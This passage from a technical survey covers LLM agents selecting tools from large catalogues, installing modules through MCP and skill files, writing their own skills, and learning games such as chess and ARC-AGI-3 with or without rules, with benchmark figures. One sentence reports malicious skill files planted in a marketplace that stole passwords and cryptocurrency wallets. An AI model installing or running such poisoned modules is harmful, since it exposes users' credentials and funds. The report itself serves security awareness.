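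The result also depends on counting a search as successful if it finds one suitable tool. If a task needs all four tools, a random list of 20 contains them only about 1% of the time, and a perfect search scores 6.5 bits instead of 0.28. The measure therefore shows why a search should not be judged by its success rate alone, but it does not determine how long the list should be.

In May 2026, some of the same researchers tested whether shorter lists help. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small program to choose the length of the list for each request. Its reward for including the right tool was larger when the list was short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to pick one tool from each list. The test used 120 requests and a catalogue of 370 functions.

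| Length of list | Right tool on the list | Picked when on the list | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Variable, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |

Claude chose more accurately from the variable lists, but always showing five tools gave slightly better results overall. The difference was only two requests out of 120, so the two methods were about equally good. The 93.1% and 87.1% figures are also not quite comparable, because the variable lists more often left out the right tool on harder requests.

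This is clearest for the 23 requests where the search ranked the right tool between second and fifth. When a variable-length list included the right tool, Claude picked it 76.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% for lists of five. But the variable-length lists included it for only 62.3% of these requests, so overall accuracy with them was about 48%, below the 60.9% for lists of five. Shorter lists make the choice easier, but here they excluded the right tool too often to improve accuracy.

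### Requests that need several tools

Many requests need more than one tool, and a shortlist that contains only some of them may be useless. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports searches of a catalogue of 121 tools. Shortlists of three tools contained at least one right tool for 97.1% of requests, but on average only 59.6% of the right tools for a request. With shortlists of ten, the figures were 98.6% and 90.6%.

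Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured how often a retrieved list of tools contains every tool a request needs. In a large collection of requests, lists of ten tools were complete for 58–67% of those that needed one tool, depending on the search method, but for only 8–17% of those that needed four or more.

Zhang's main test used 345 requests in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where a typical request needs six functions out of 456. Most methods produced a complete list of 16 for fewer than 10% of requests. Two methods did much better:

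- COLT, which Zhang trained on 90 example requests from AppWorld, succeeded on 32.8%.
- AnyTool, in which a language model explores the catalogue app by app, needed no training and succeeded on 30.1%. It typically called the model 31 times and took about five minutes per request.

AnyTool usually found the function that the request mentioned but often missed the ones that supply its inputs, such as a login that produces a credential. Li and colleagues had the same problem with cloud tools, where creating a load balancer (which spreads traffic over several servers) first requires a network. They worked out in advance which tools depend on which, and added the missing ones to the list automatically. This requires a catalogue with enough information about inputs and outputs, but none of the 257 tools in another of Zhang's tests had a formal description of its output.

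Zhang tested how much completeness matters by giving an agent 60 AppWorld tasks with COLT's lists. The agent, which used the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, completed all 21 tasks with complete lists but only 2 of the other 39. Those 39 may have been harder, but that cannot explain most of the gap, because the agent completed 26 of them when it received exactly the functions it needed.

Zhang's results show a weakness in shortlists, not the upper limit of what agents can do. Zhang did not test the agent with the descriptions of all the AppWorld functions, which come to about 65,000 tokens and would have fitted in the model's context. An agent that can search again when it notices something missing also has a better chance than one with a fixed list.

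### Stronger models

Better models depend less on shortlists. Anthropic gave its models a tool for searching the catalogue, so they could load descriptions only when needed. In its internal tests with large catalogues, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the newer Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 did better without the search tool than Opus 4 did with it. In one example, the tool also cut the text loaded before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

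Tasks that combine several tools remained harder. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led a benchmark of such tasks with 62.3%. GPT-5 had scored 44.5% when the benchmark came out. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the best systems would probably score well above 62.3% now.

A newer comparison suggests that better models help most when an agent has to find its own tools. Zhang cites GatewayBench, an October 2026 benchmark of software that connects agents to tools. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered the success rate by 11.9 points on average when the software showed the agent every tool, and by 37.6 points when the agent had to search for them in stages.

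## Finding, installing and writing new modules

Skill at choosing modules doesn't help when the right one is missing from the catalogue. In the fourth item on magfrump's list, the owner of a new iPhone asks to play Words With Friends with Danny, and the phone has to fetch the game first. Some agents now write the missing module themselves.

### The phone request in six steps

1. Notice that something is missing. The assistant compares the request with the apps on the phone and finds that none of them fits.
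2. Search. It looks for the game in an app store, which is easy here because the user has named it.
3. Judge. It picks the real Words With Friends from a page of similar games and imitations.
4. Install. It downloads the game.
5. Configure. It signs in, gets any permissions it needs and finds the right Danny.
6. Use. It starts the game, and Danny has an invitation waiting.

The evidence from phones is strongest for the last step. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Intelligence, an agent that carries out tasks in popular phone apps and asks the user to confirm any purchase, according to Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*. It taps and scrolls on the same screen a person sees, so the app's maker does not have to build a special connection. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) describes trying it that November. Gemini compared Uber rides to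 the airport and reported the prices. After some back-and-forth, it also filled a grocery basket and repeated an old coffee order. It asked for permission the first time it used each app and left the final payment to Singh.

These errands show Gemini using apps, but they don't show it finding or installing one. The coffee order depended on an app that already contained a past order. Gemini also works only in apps on Google's supported list, so a newly installed game would have to be on that list.

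Other assistants are further from magfrump's example because they do not run on the phone. *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Duet works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, and cannot change the phone's system controls. Duet also depends on other companies' cooperation. It works well with Walmart, which has built a gateway for agents, but Amazon has made clear that it does not want to build one, and a game company could refuse too.

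Agents already do all six steps on an ordinary computer. If a programming agent needs to read an unusual file format, it can find a suitable library, install it with one command, read the instructions and carry on. Researchers have also automated the search on a large scale. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Deploy-Master that identified more than 50,000 runnable tools in public code repositories. Phones normally require their owner to approve an installation, so the remaining obstacle in magfrump's example is probably permission as much as ability.

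### Connecting a module that was not there before

An agent that finds a new program still needs a way to communicate with it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides a standard way to do this, without new connecting code for each program. A program that follows the protocol, called an MCP server, can offer tools, data to read and ready-made instructions. It can also notify the harness when its list of tools changes, so a new tool can become available during a task.

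Public registries help agents find these servers. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, stores descriptions of servers and leaves the code itself elsewhere. A simplified entry for an invented server might look like this:

```
{"name": "com.example/word-games",
 "description": "Start and play word games with friends",
 "package": "word-games-server",
 "settings": ["ACCOUNT_KEY"]}
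```

A harness can search the descriptions, download the package, ask the user for the account key and start the server. The model can then call the server's tools in addition to those it already had. These actions correspond to steps 2 to 5 of the phone request.

With on-demand tool search, a model looks up tool descriptions only when it needs them, but it can find only tools that somebody has already connected. An agent given magfrump's request would search those tools first, then try a registry if none of them fit.

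### Skill files

A tool gives an agent something to run, but the agent may still not know how to do the job well. A skill file is a written package of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the most common format in October 2025. Each package is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which might begin like this:

```
---
name: start-word-game
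description: Starts a word game with a friend. Use when
  the user names a game and an opponent.
---
1. Check whether the game is installed. If not, ask to install it.
2. Search for the friend by username before using the contact list.
3. Confirm that the invitation appears under "Your games".
```

At first the harness shows the model only the name and description. If the description matches the task, the model opens the rest of the file, and it opens scripts and other documents only when the instructions call for them. This saves space, because the median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens. A hundred of them would take roughly 120,000 tokens, while 100 descriptions of 30 tokens each take 3,000. However, an agent may never open a good file if its description is vague.

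Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define a skill formally as four parts:

*S* = (*C*, π, *T*, *R*)

*C* is the condition under which the skill applies. In this example, the user must want to play a game with somebody. The policy π determines what to do next, *T* determines when to stop, and *R* is the interface, which consists of the skill's name, inputs and outputs. Unlike a skill, a plan for a single task has no reusable interface, and a simple tool has no rules for when to start and stop.

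In spring 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues counted about 2 million skill files published by people and agents, up from 37,000 that January (*SkillsBench*, 2026). They removed duplicates within each source but not across sources, and the average file scored 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale. Installing strangers' code is also a security risk. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

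With so many files available, judging them becomes a large part of the work. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao et al., 2026) tests this step by mixing the right files for a task with two unrelated ones and three that look similar but do not apply. It scores the agent's selection with F1, the combination of precision and recall that researchers also use for parsers. An agent that opens the one right file and one lookalike scores 2/3. If no file in the library applies, the agent gets full marks only for choosing none. That case tests the first step of the phone request, noticing that something is missing.

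### Agents that write their own modules

Sometimes no suitable module exists, so an agent has to write one. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, was an early language-model agent that built its own library of modules. It played the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs. Voyager ran each program, returned any errors to GPT-4 for another attempt, and had GPT-4 check whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager stored the program with a description so that it could find it later and use it in longer programs. Without the completion check, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of item.

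ByteDance's MUSE-Autoskill, from May 2026, applies a similar loop to skill files. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, describe how it works:

1. When no existing file fits, the agent specifies what a new one should do, with its inputs and outputs.
2. The agent writes SKILL.md and any scripts. If there are scripts, it may also write tests for them.
3. The system runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do no damage.
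4. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, edits the package and tries again.
5. Once the package passes, the system registers it, and its description appears in the catalogue that the agent sees at the start of later tasks.

The agent also keeps notes on each file, such as quirks of a data format. It can merge files that overlap and remove those that keep failing. But files that contain only text can't be run, so they get a weaker check based on how the work went. And since the same agent writes the scripts and the tests, it can repeat a misunderstanding in both.

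### SkillsBench

SkillsBench is the most direct test of whether skill files help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and software engineering. Its makers estimate that a specialist without AI would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks, more than four hours for 28 and less than an hour for the other six. A program checks each result, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. There are three conditions:

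- No skill files. The agent gets only the task.
- Curated files. The agent also gets files that people selected or wrote. These must teach a kind of task without giving away the answer to this one.
- Self-written files. One session of the agent looks at the task and writes skill files, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempts the task with only those files.

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness under the first two conditions, with three attempts per task. On average, curated files raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Only three combinations also went through the third condition:

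| Harness and model | No files | Self-written files | Curated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

For these three, curated files raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points compared with having no files, while files the agents wrote themselves lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. These numbers come from the current version of SkillsBench. The February 2026 version, which Jiang and colleagues cite, reported an average gain of 16.2 points from curated files and an average loss of 1.3 points from self-written ones. The two versions tested different models, so the larger loss does not show that newer models write worse files.

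Curated files helped most when a task depended on a procedure the model was unlikely to choose on its own. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a curated file, they improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a file that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the code for it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), which models already know well. Curated files lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they led the agent to use a complicated method when a simple one would have worked.

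An ordinary user would probably gain less than 16.6 points from skill files, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. The benchmark's files were also better than most, averaging 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public files in general.

### Why the self-written files did badly

Li and colleagues read the records of a small number of runs, which they picked because the differences between conditions were extreme. They found several problems:

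- In 10 of 12 records from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent solving the task never opened the self-written files.
- In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, and writing the files could use up the effort meant for the task. In one case the first session had already produced a correct 3D model but did not hand it in, because its instructions were not to solve the task.
- Some files contained confident mistakes. One insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent that trusted it reported a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000.

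The third example is weaker than it looks, because a later version of the benchmark's checking program also accepts the millimetre reading. The first is more puzzling, because an agent can't be misled by a file it never opens, yet Codex and Gemini CLI each lost more than 11 points. Missing runs explain little of this, since they were only about 1% of the total for Codex and 3% for Gemini CLI. Perhaps the audited runs were unusual, or the separate round of testing differed in some other way. In either case, the loss of 8 to 11 points is not a clean measure of how bad the files were.

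In the clearest success, a file that Claude Code had written for itself helped it fix a web page that shifted as it loaded. But the file listed the components that needed repair, so it gave away the answer to that task and would be of little use on another page.

### When self-written files help

Lin and colleagues got the opposite result on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks. With GPT-5.5 as its model, MUSE-Autoskill scored 46.95% without skill files, 53.42% with files it had made and 59.67% with human-written ones. An important difference from SkillsBench is that the agent first tried each task and then turned a usable record of its attempt into a skill file. It then did the same task again with the file.

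It produced files for 47 tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. The table's figures for those 28 follow from the published averages.

| Skill files | 47 tasks with a self-made file | Other 28 tasks | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Self-made | 85.2% | 0% (no file) | 53.4% |
| Human-written | 81.2% | about 24% | 59.7% |

The agent therefore made files only for tasks it could already sometimes do. Its own files made it more reliable on those tasks and were slightly better than the human-written ones. For example, it had met the requirements for a car's cruise control in two of five runs, and with its own file it met them in every run. Only human-written files helped on tasks it could not do at all.

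Each file came from an attempt at the same task it was tested on, so these results are also weak evidence about new tasks. The files raised the score of a different agent, Hermes, from 37.2% to 51.9%, but on the same tasks. On a second benchmark, files that MUSE-Autoskill wrote itself raised its score from 43% to 48%, compared with 72% for human-written files. The gain from its own files is five more successes in 100 single attempts, which could be chance.

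Codex with GPT-5.5 lost 11.3 points in SkillsBench but gained 2.7 in the study by Lin and colleagues, where it made its files without MUSE-Autoskill's system. Writing the file after an attempt therefore probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, finds that checking files before admitting them and repairing them later repeatedly turn out to matter. Testing may therefore explain part of MUSE-Autoskill's larger gain of 6.5 points, but the two agents differ in too many other ways to be sure.

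SkillFoundry, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the writing agent outside sources, which SkillsBench did not. It searches scientific documentation, code and papers for procedures and turns them into skill files. It then runs each file, repairs it if it fails, and discards it if repairs do not work. Shen and colleagues built 286 files this way from 394 sources. On MoSciBench, a set of scientific data problems, the files raised a programming agent's average accuracy from 61.2% to 66.7% and improved its results on five of six datasets. Judging from the percentages, each dataset seems to have only about 15 questions, so the gain on most of them is probably one or two more correct answers.

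Two further experiments come close to magfrump's example, because SkillFoundry had to build a missing module on request. In the first, Codex had to identify the types of 228,635 cells from a developing human heart. It labelled 68.5% correctly by itself and 82.9% with a file that SkillFoundry wrote for the job. SpatialAgent, a specialist system with tools chosen by experts, reached 87.1%. The second experiment used Biomni, a biomedical agent with no built-in procedure for scDRS, a program that links diseases and other traits to particular cells. Biomni often left out a setting that filters noisy data. With SkillFoundry's file, its average error fell from 0.11 to 0.02, and two of its three runs matched the experts' results exactly. Each experiment used a single dataset and few repetitions, but together they show that an agent can get a procedure it lacks from published sources, without a person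 writing the file.

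## Learning a skill by practice, with and without the rules

An agent can copy a published procedure, but it has to learn a completely new game by playing it. Two items on magfrump's list concern this kind of learning, both using chess as the example. In item 6, the learner plays against itself. In item 8, it starts inside a "chess environment" without being told the rules. A learner that knows the rules can work out where a move leads before making it. A learner that doesn't know them must also discover which moves are possible, what they do and what counts as winning.

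### AIXI

Both items refer to AIXI, the ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible up to a final step *m*. It assumes only that some computer program produces the observations and rewards in response to its actions.

AIXI considers every program that fits its whole history so far. A program *q* with a length of ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ(*q*), so each additional bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for most. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward:

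*aₜ* = argmax over *aₜ* Σ over *oₜrₜ* … max over *aₘ* Σ over *oₘrₘ* of (*rₜ* + … + *rₘ*) × Σ over *q* of 2^−ℓ(*q*)

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards. At each future step, AIXI takes the best action (max) and averages over what it might then observe (Σ). The last sum covers the programs that would produce the entire sequence, both the real past and the imagined future.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0 for move A, while the longer one predicts 10. Both predict a reward of 1 for move B. The expected reward is 10/9, or about 1.1, for A and 1 for B, so AIXI plays A even though it will probably get nothing.

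If AIXI played chess for a reward, it would not need anyone to explain the rules, because it would discard programs that got the rules wrong whenever they mispredicted what happened. It could still never try a good move because it wrongly expected the move to be bad.

No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these, so a computer cannot work out which programs belong in the sum. Hutter also defined a version that limits the programs' length and running time, but the work doubles with each extra bit of length. A limit of 100 bits, about 13 typed characters, allows more than 10³⁰ programs.

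In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with simple models that predict the next bit from the last few bits of history. A method called context tree weighting (CTW) averages over a vast number of these models without listing them, and gives small models more weight. The agent estimates expected rewards by simulating many possible futures and averaging the results, which is the Monte Carlo (MC) part.

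The same agent learned several small games without knowing their rules, including tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random and a simplified form of poker. In tic-tac-toe it lost points for playing on an occupied square, so it had to learn even which moves were legal, and it needed several hundred thousand steps to play well. In a version of *Pac-Man* that showed it only part of the maze, it kept improving but remained far from the best possible play. Item 8 had therefore already been achieved for tic-tac-toe when magfrump wrote the list, but chess was far out of reach.

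### AlphaZero learns with the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games to study. For any position *s*, its neural network estimates the probability *P* that each move is the best one, and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). Training repeats four steps:

1. AlphaZero searches ahead from the current position. It builds a tree of possible moves and uses the rules to work out the position after each one. At every branch it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

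   *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*, *a*) count its visits to the position and to the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried.
2. After 800 passes through the tree, AlphaZero plays a move, usually one of the most visited.
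3. When the game ends, training moves the network's values closer to the final result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

The search chooses better moves than the network alone would, and the network then learns to suggest those moves from the start. This improves the next search.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. After four hours it passed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is item 6 with a different learner. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, so AlphaZero trained on roughly 240 times as many.

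### MuZero learns without most of them

DeepMind's MuZero followed in 2019. It searches in much the same way as AlphaZero, but it learns its own model of the game and does not use the rules to look ahead. The model has three parts:

*s*₀ = *h*(observations so far)

*rₖ*, *sₖ* = *g*(*sₖ*₋₁, *aₖ*)

*pₖ*, *vₖ* = *f*(*sₖ*)

The function *h* turns MuZero's observations into an internal state, a large set of numbers. The function *g* predicts the reward and the next state from a state and a move, and *f* estimates the best moves and the value from any state. Training adjusts all three together so that the predicted rewards, values and moves match what later happened in play. An internal state does not have to resemble a chessboard, as long as it leads to good predictions.

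MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. DeepMind reported the board-game training as one million updates, each on a batch of 2,048 positions, not as a number of games. For each Atari game, MuZero learned from 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The professional tester whose scores are the usual human benchmark had practised each game for about two hours.

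MuZero still had some help with chess:

- It received the exact position of every piece, along with earlier positions.
- It received a list of the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it imagined.
- The environment reported when the game was over and who had won.
- DeepMind designed the search for games in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss.

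MuZero therefore came close to meeting item 8. The list of legal moves is probably a small part of the gap, since MC-AIXI-CTW learned to avoid illegal moves in tic-tac-toe by being penalized for them. The amount of practice MuZero needed is a bigger weakness, and it had to train a new network from scratch for every game.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs a particular task. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at one task and remain unable to do anything else. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it used, and how different the new task is from earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines AGI as a system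 that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems it was not designed or trained for.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees about three pairs of grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles require more steps of reasoning.

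CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is one of the most efficient learners on these puzzles. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, taking about 20 minutes on one graphics card. With only 76,000 parameters, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Liao and Gu helped it by building some of the puzzles' symmetries into the network.

Large systems have since come close to perfect scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. But some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the benchmark's colours by their correct code numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that developers had trained models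 on large numbers of such puzzles, deliberately or not. If so, a high score partly reflects the kind of practice the test was supposed to rule out.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is much closer to magfrump's item 8. Chess could no longer serve as the test because its rules appear many times in language models' training data, so the foundation set up a small studio to invent new games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells AI models to win but not how. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

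Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later ones combine it with new ideas. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To limit success by luck, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some opening levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can. Similarly, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual people averaged 60% on the earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, although panels of people solved every puzzle.

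The score depends on the number of actions the AI needs compared with first-time human players. For each level, the testers rank the people who completed it by number of actions and use the upper median, for example the third best of five, as the baseline *h*. If the AI needs *a* actions,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on:

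game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *Sₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

An unfinished level scores zero. The overall score is the average over all games.

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1% for the level. Suppose a game has three levels and the AI finishes two:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
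| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25%. The AI finished two of the three levels, but it lost points for being slow on one and for failing the level that counts most.

Two caps limit the credit for beating the human baseline. A level can score at most 115% according to the paper's text, though the printed formula would allow 1.15², or 132%. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completed, which is 3/6 = 50% in the example.

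The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves without penalty. Even AIXI, which needs infinite computation, would not be penalized for it. The score also does not account for what a model learned before the test, so it covers only the part of Chollet's definition that concerns how much new experience a system needs.

### Scores from March to December 2026

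The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for its competition. The official leaderboard uses only private games because the public ones are easier and developers can study them.

At the launch, every leading model scored 0.5% or less. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, except for any notes the model writes for later. The other, a "provider adapter", uses the model company's own features to keep that reasoning and condense it when it grows too long.

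The table gives official scores. The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December figures from Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
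| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The difference between the two columns comes mostly from memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it was between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. More reasoning on each move can partly make up for lost memory, but it helps little when the model keeps its memory.

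The foundation originally wanted no harnesses on its official leaderboard, because people can play the games without special preparation. It changed its position in July, after OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning between moves. OpenAI ran that test itself, so it probably used the easier public games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format.

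Human players remember their earlier moves, so a model that can do the same is more comparable to them, and the adapter contains no hints about the games. For these reasons, the adapter scores are better evidence on item 8, while the standard scores are better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Learning from few actions was still expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 per solved game.

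Developers may also have prepared their models for this type of game. Anthropic finished Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. This fits with practice on similar games but does not prove it, or show whether the later models have the same weakness.

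Entrants in the foundation's competition may prepare for the benchmark as much as they like, but their software must run offline. Tufa Labs won in 2026 with a score of 72.56%. Its system was built for the benchmark and ran with limited computing power, so its score is not comparable with those of general models.

### The same games with the rules supplied

Magfrump's two items suggest an experiment in which the same player plays the same game with and without the rules. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiG-bench* with 70 games they designed. The games use short strings of text instead of pictures, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

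In one game, the player has learned that activating the letter *n* builds a bridge across a barrier. The next level has a barrier three times as wide. Many of the games have a practice area, where the player can discover by experimenting that standing on the symbol *~* makes the bridge three times as long. It then has to return to the level, carry the *~* to the barrier and build the bridge from there. Other games have rules such as "Lilies grow only on the graves of roses."

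Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules and 69 with them. The rules explained how the game worked and how to win, but gave no strategies. With the rules, the model also almost stopped using the practice areas. So nearly all the difficulty of these games for this model was in finding out the rules.

This does not hold for games in general, because Battleday and colleagues designed theirs to make discovery the hard part. In chess, by contrast, a beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon and still play badly for years. Items 6 and 8 therefore test partly different abilities, and a system could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

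Claude Opus 5, the strongest model that played all 70 games, won 50 without the rules. At least one person beat each game on their first attempt, but many players were puzzle enthusiasts and some games took them more than an hour. People and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about the same number of steps on levels that both completed (49 and 46 on average).

DiG-bench also helps explain why models scored so low when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people. It had scored 0.4% on the official test, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in reading the screen and keeping track of it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one game almost perfectly in the official format, but it used a specialised harness, so its result shows only that a good harness can overcome this difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation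 had cited that result as evidence that neither perception nor the format was holding models back.

### Programs and pictures as memory

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which the model writes down what it has learned as a program. The program predicts what the screen will show after each action. The agent works in a loop:

1. It writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every past action and reports each case in which the program predicts the wrong result.
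3. The agent searches for a plan inside the program, which uses up no actions in the game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue when it touched a certain object. The harness stopped the plan, and the agent had a new rule to add.

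Like AIXI, Schema looks for programs that reproduce the whole history, but it works on one program at a time and relies on a language model to propose good ones. It also plans inside a learned model of the game, as MuZero does, but it can build that model from hundreds of actions instead of millions of games. It can learn from so few actions because the language model already contains a lot of knowledge about games and programming.

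On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Claude Code, its usual programming harness. Zeng and colleagues then tested the effect of removing parts of Schema, using the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with ordinary prose lowered the score to 58.8%, and letting the agent continue its plan after a wrong prediction lowered it to 52.4%. In the latter setup, the agent once wrongly assumed that it could reuse a refuelling station, continued for 42 actions after the first sign of the error, and ran out of energy.

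A model can play the games well without writing programs. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built VISTA, which lets the model view the game as pictures and reason in ordinary language. It stores every past screen so the model can return to any of them and enlarge details. With VISTA, Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games and used 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 40.68% in the official setup, at a lower reasoning setting.

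Han and colleagues also added the parts one by one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each row below includes the changes above it.

| Setup | Score on public games |
|---|---|
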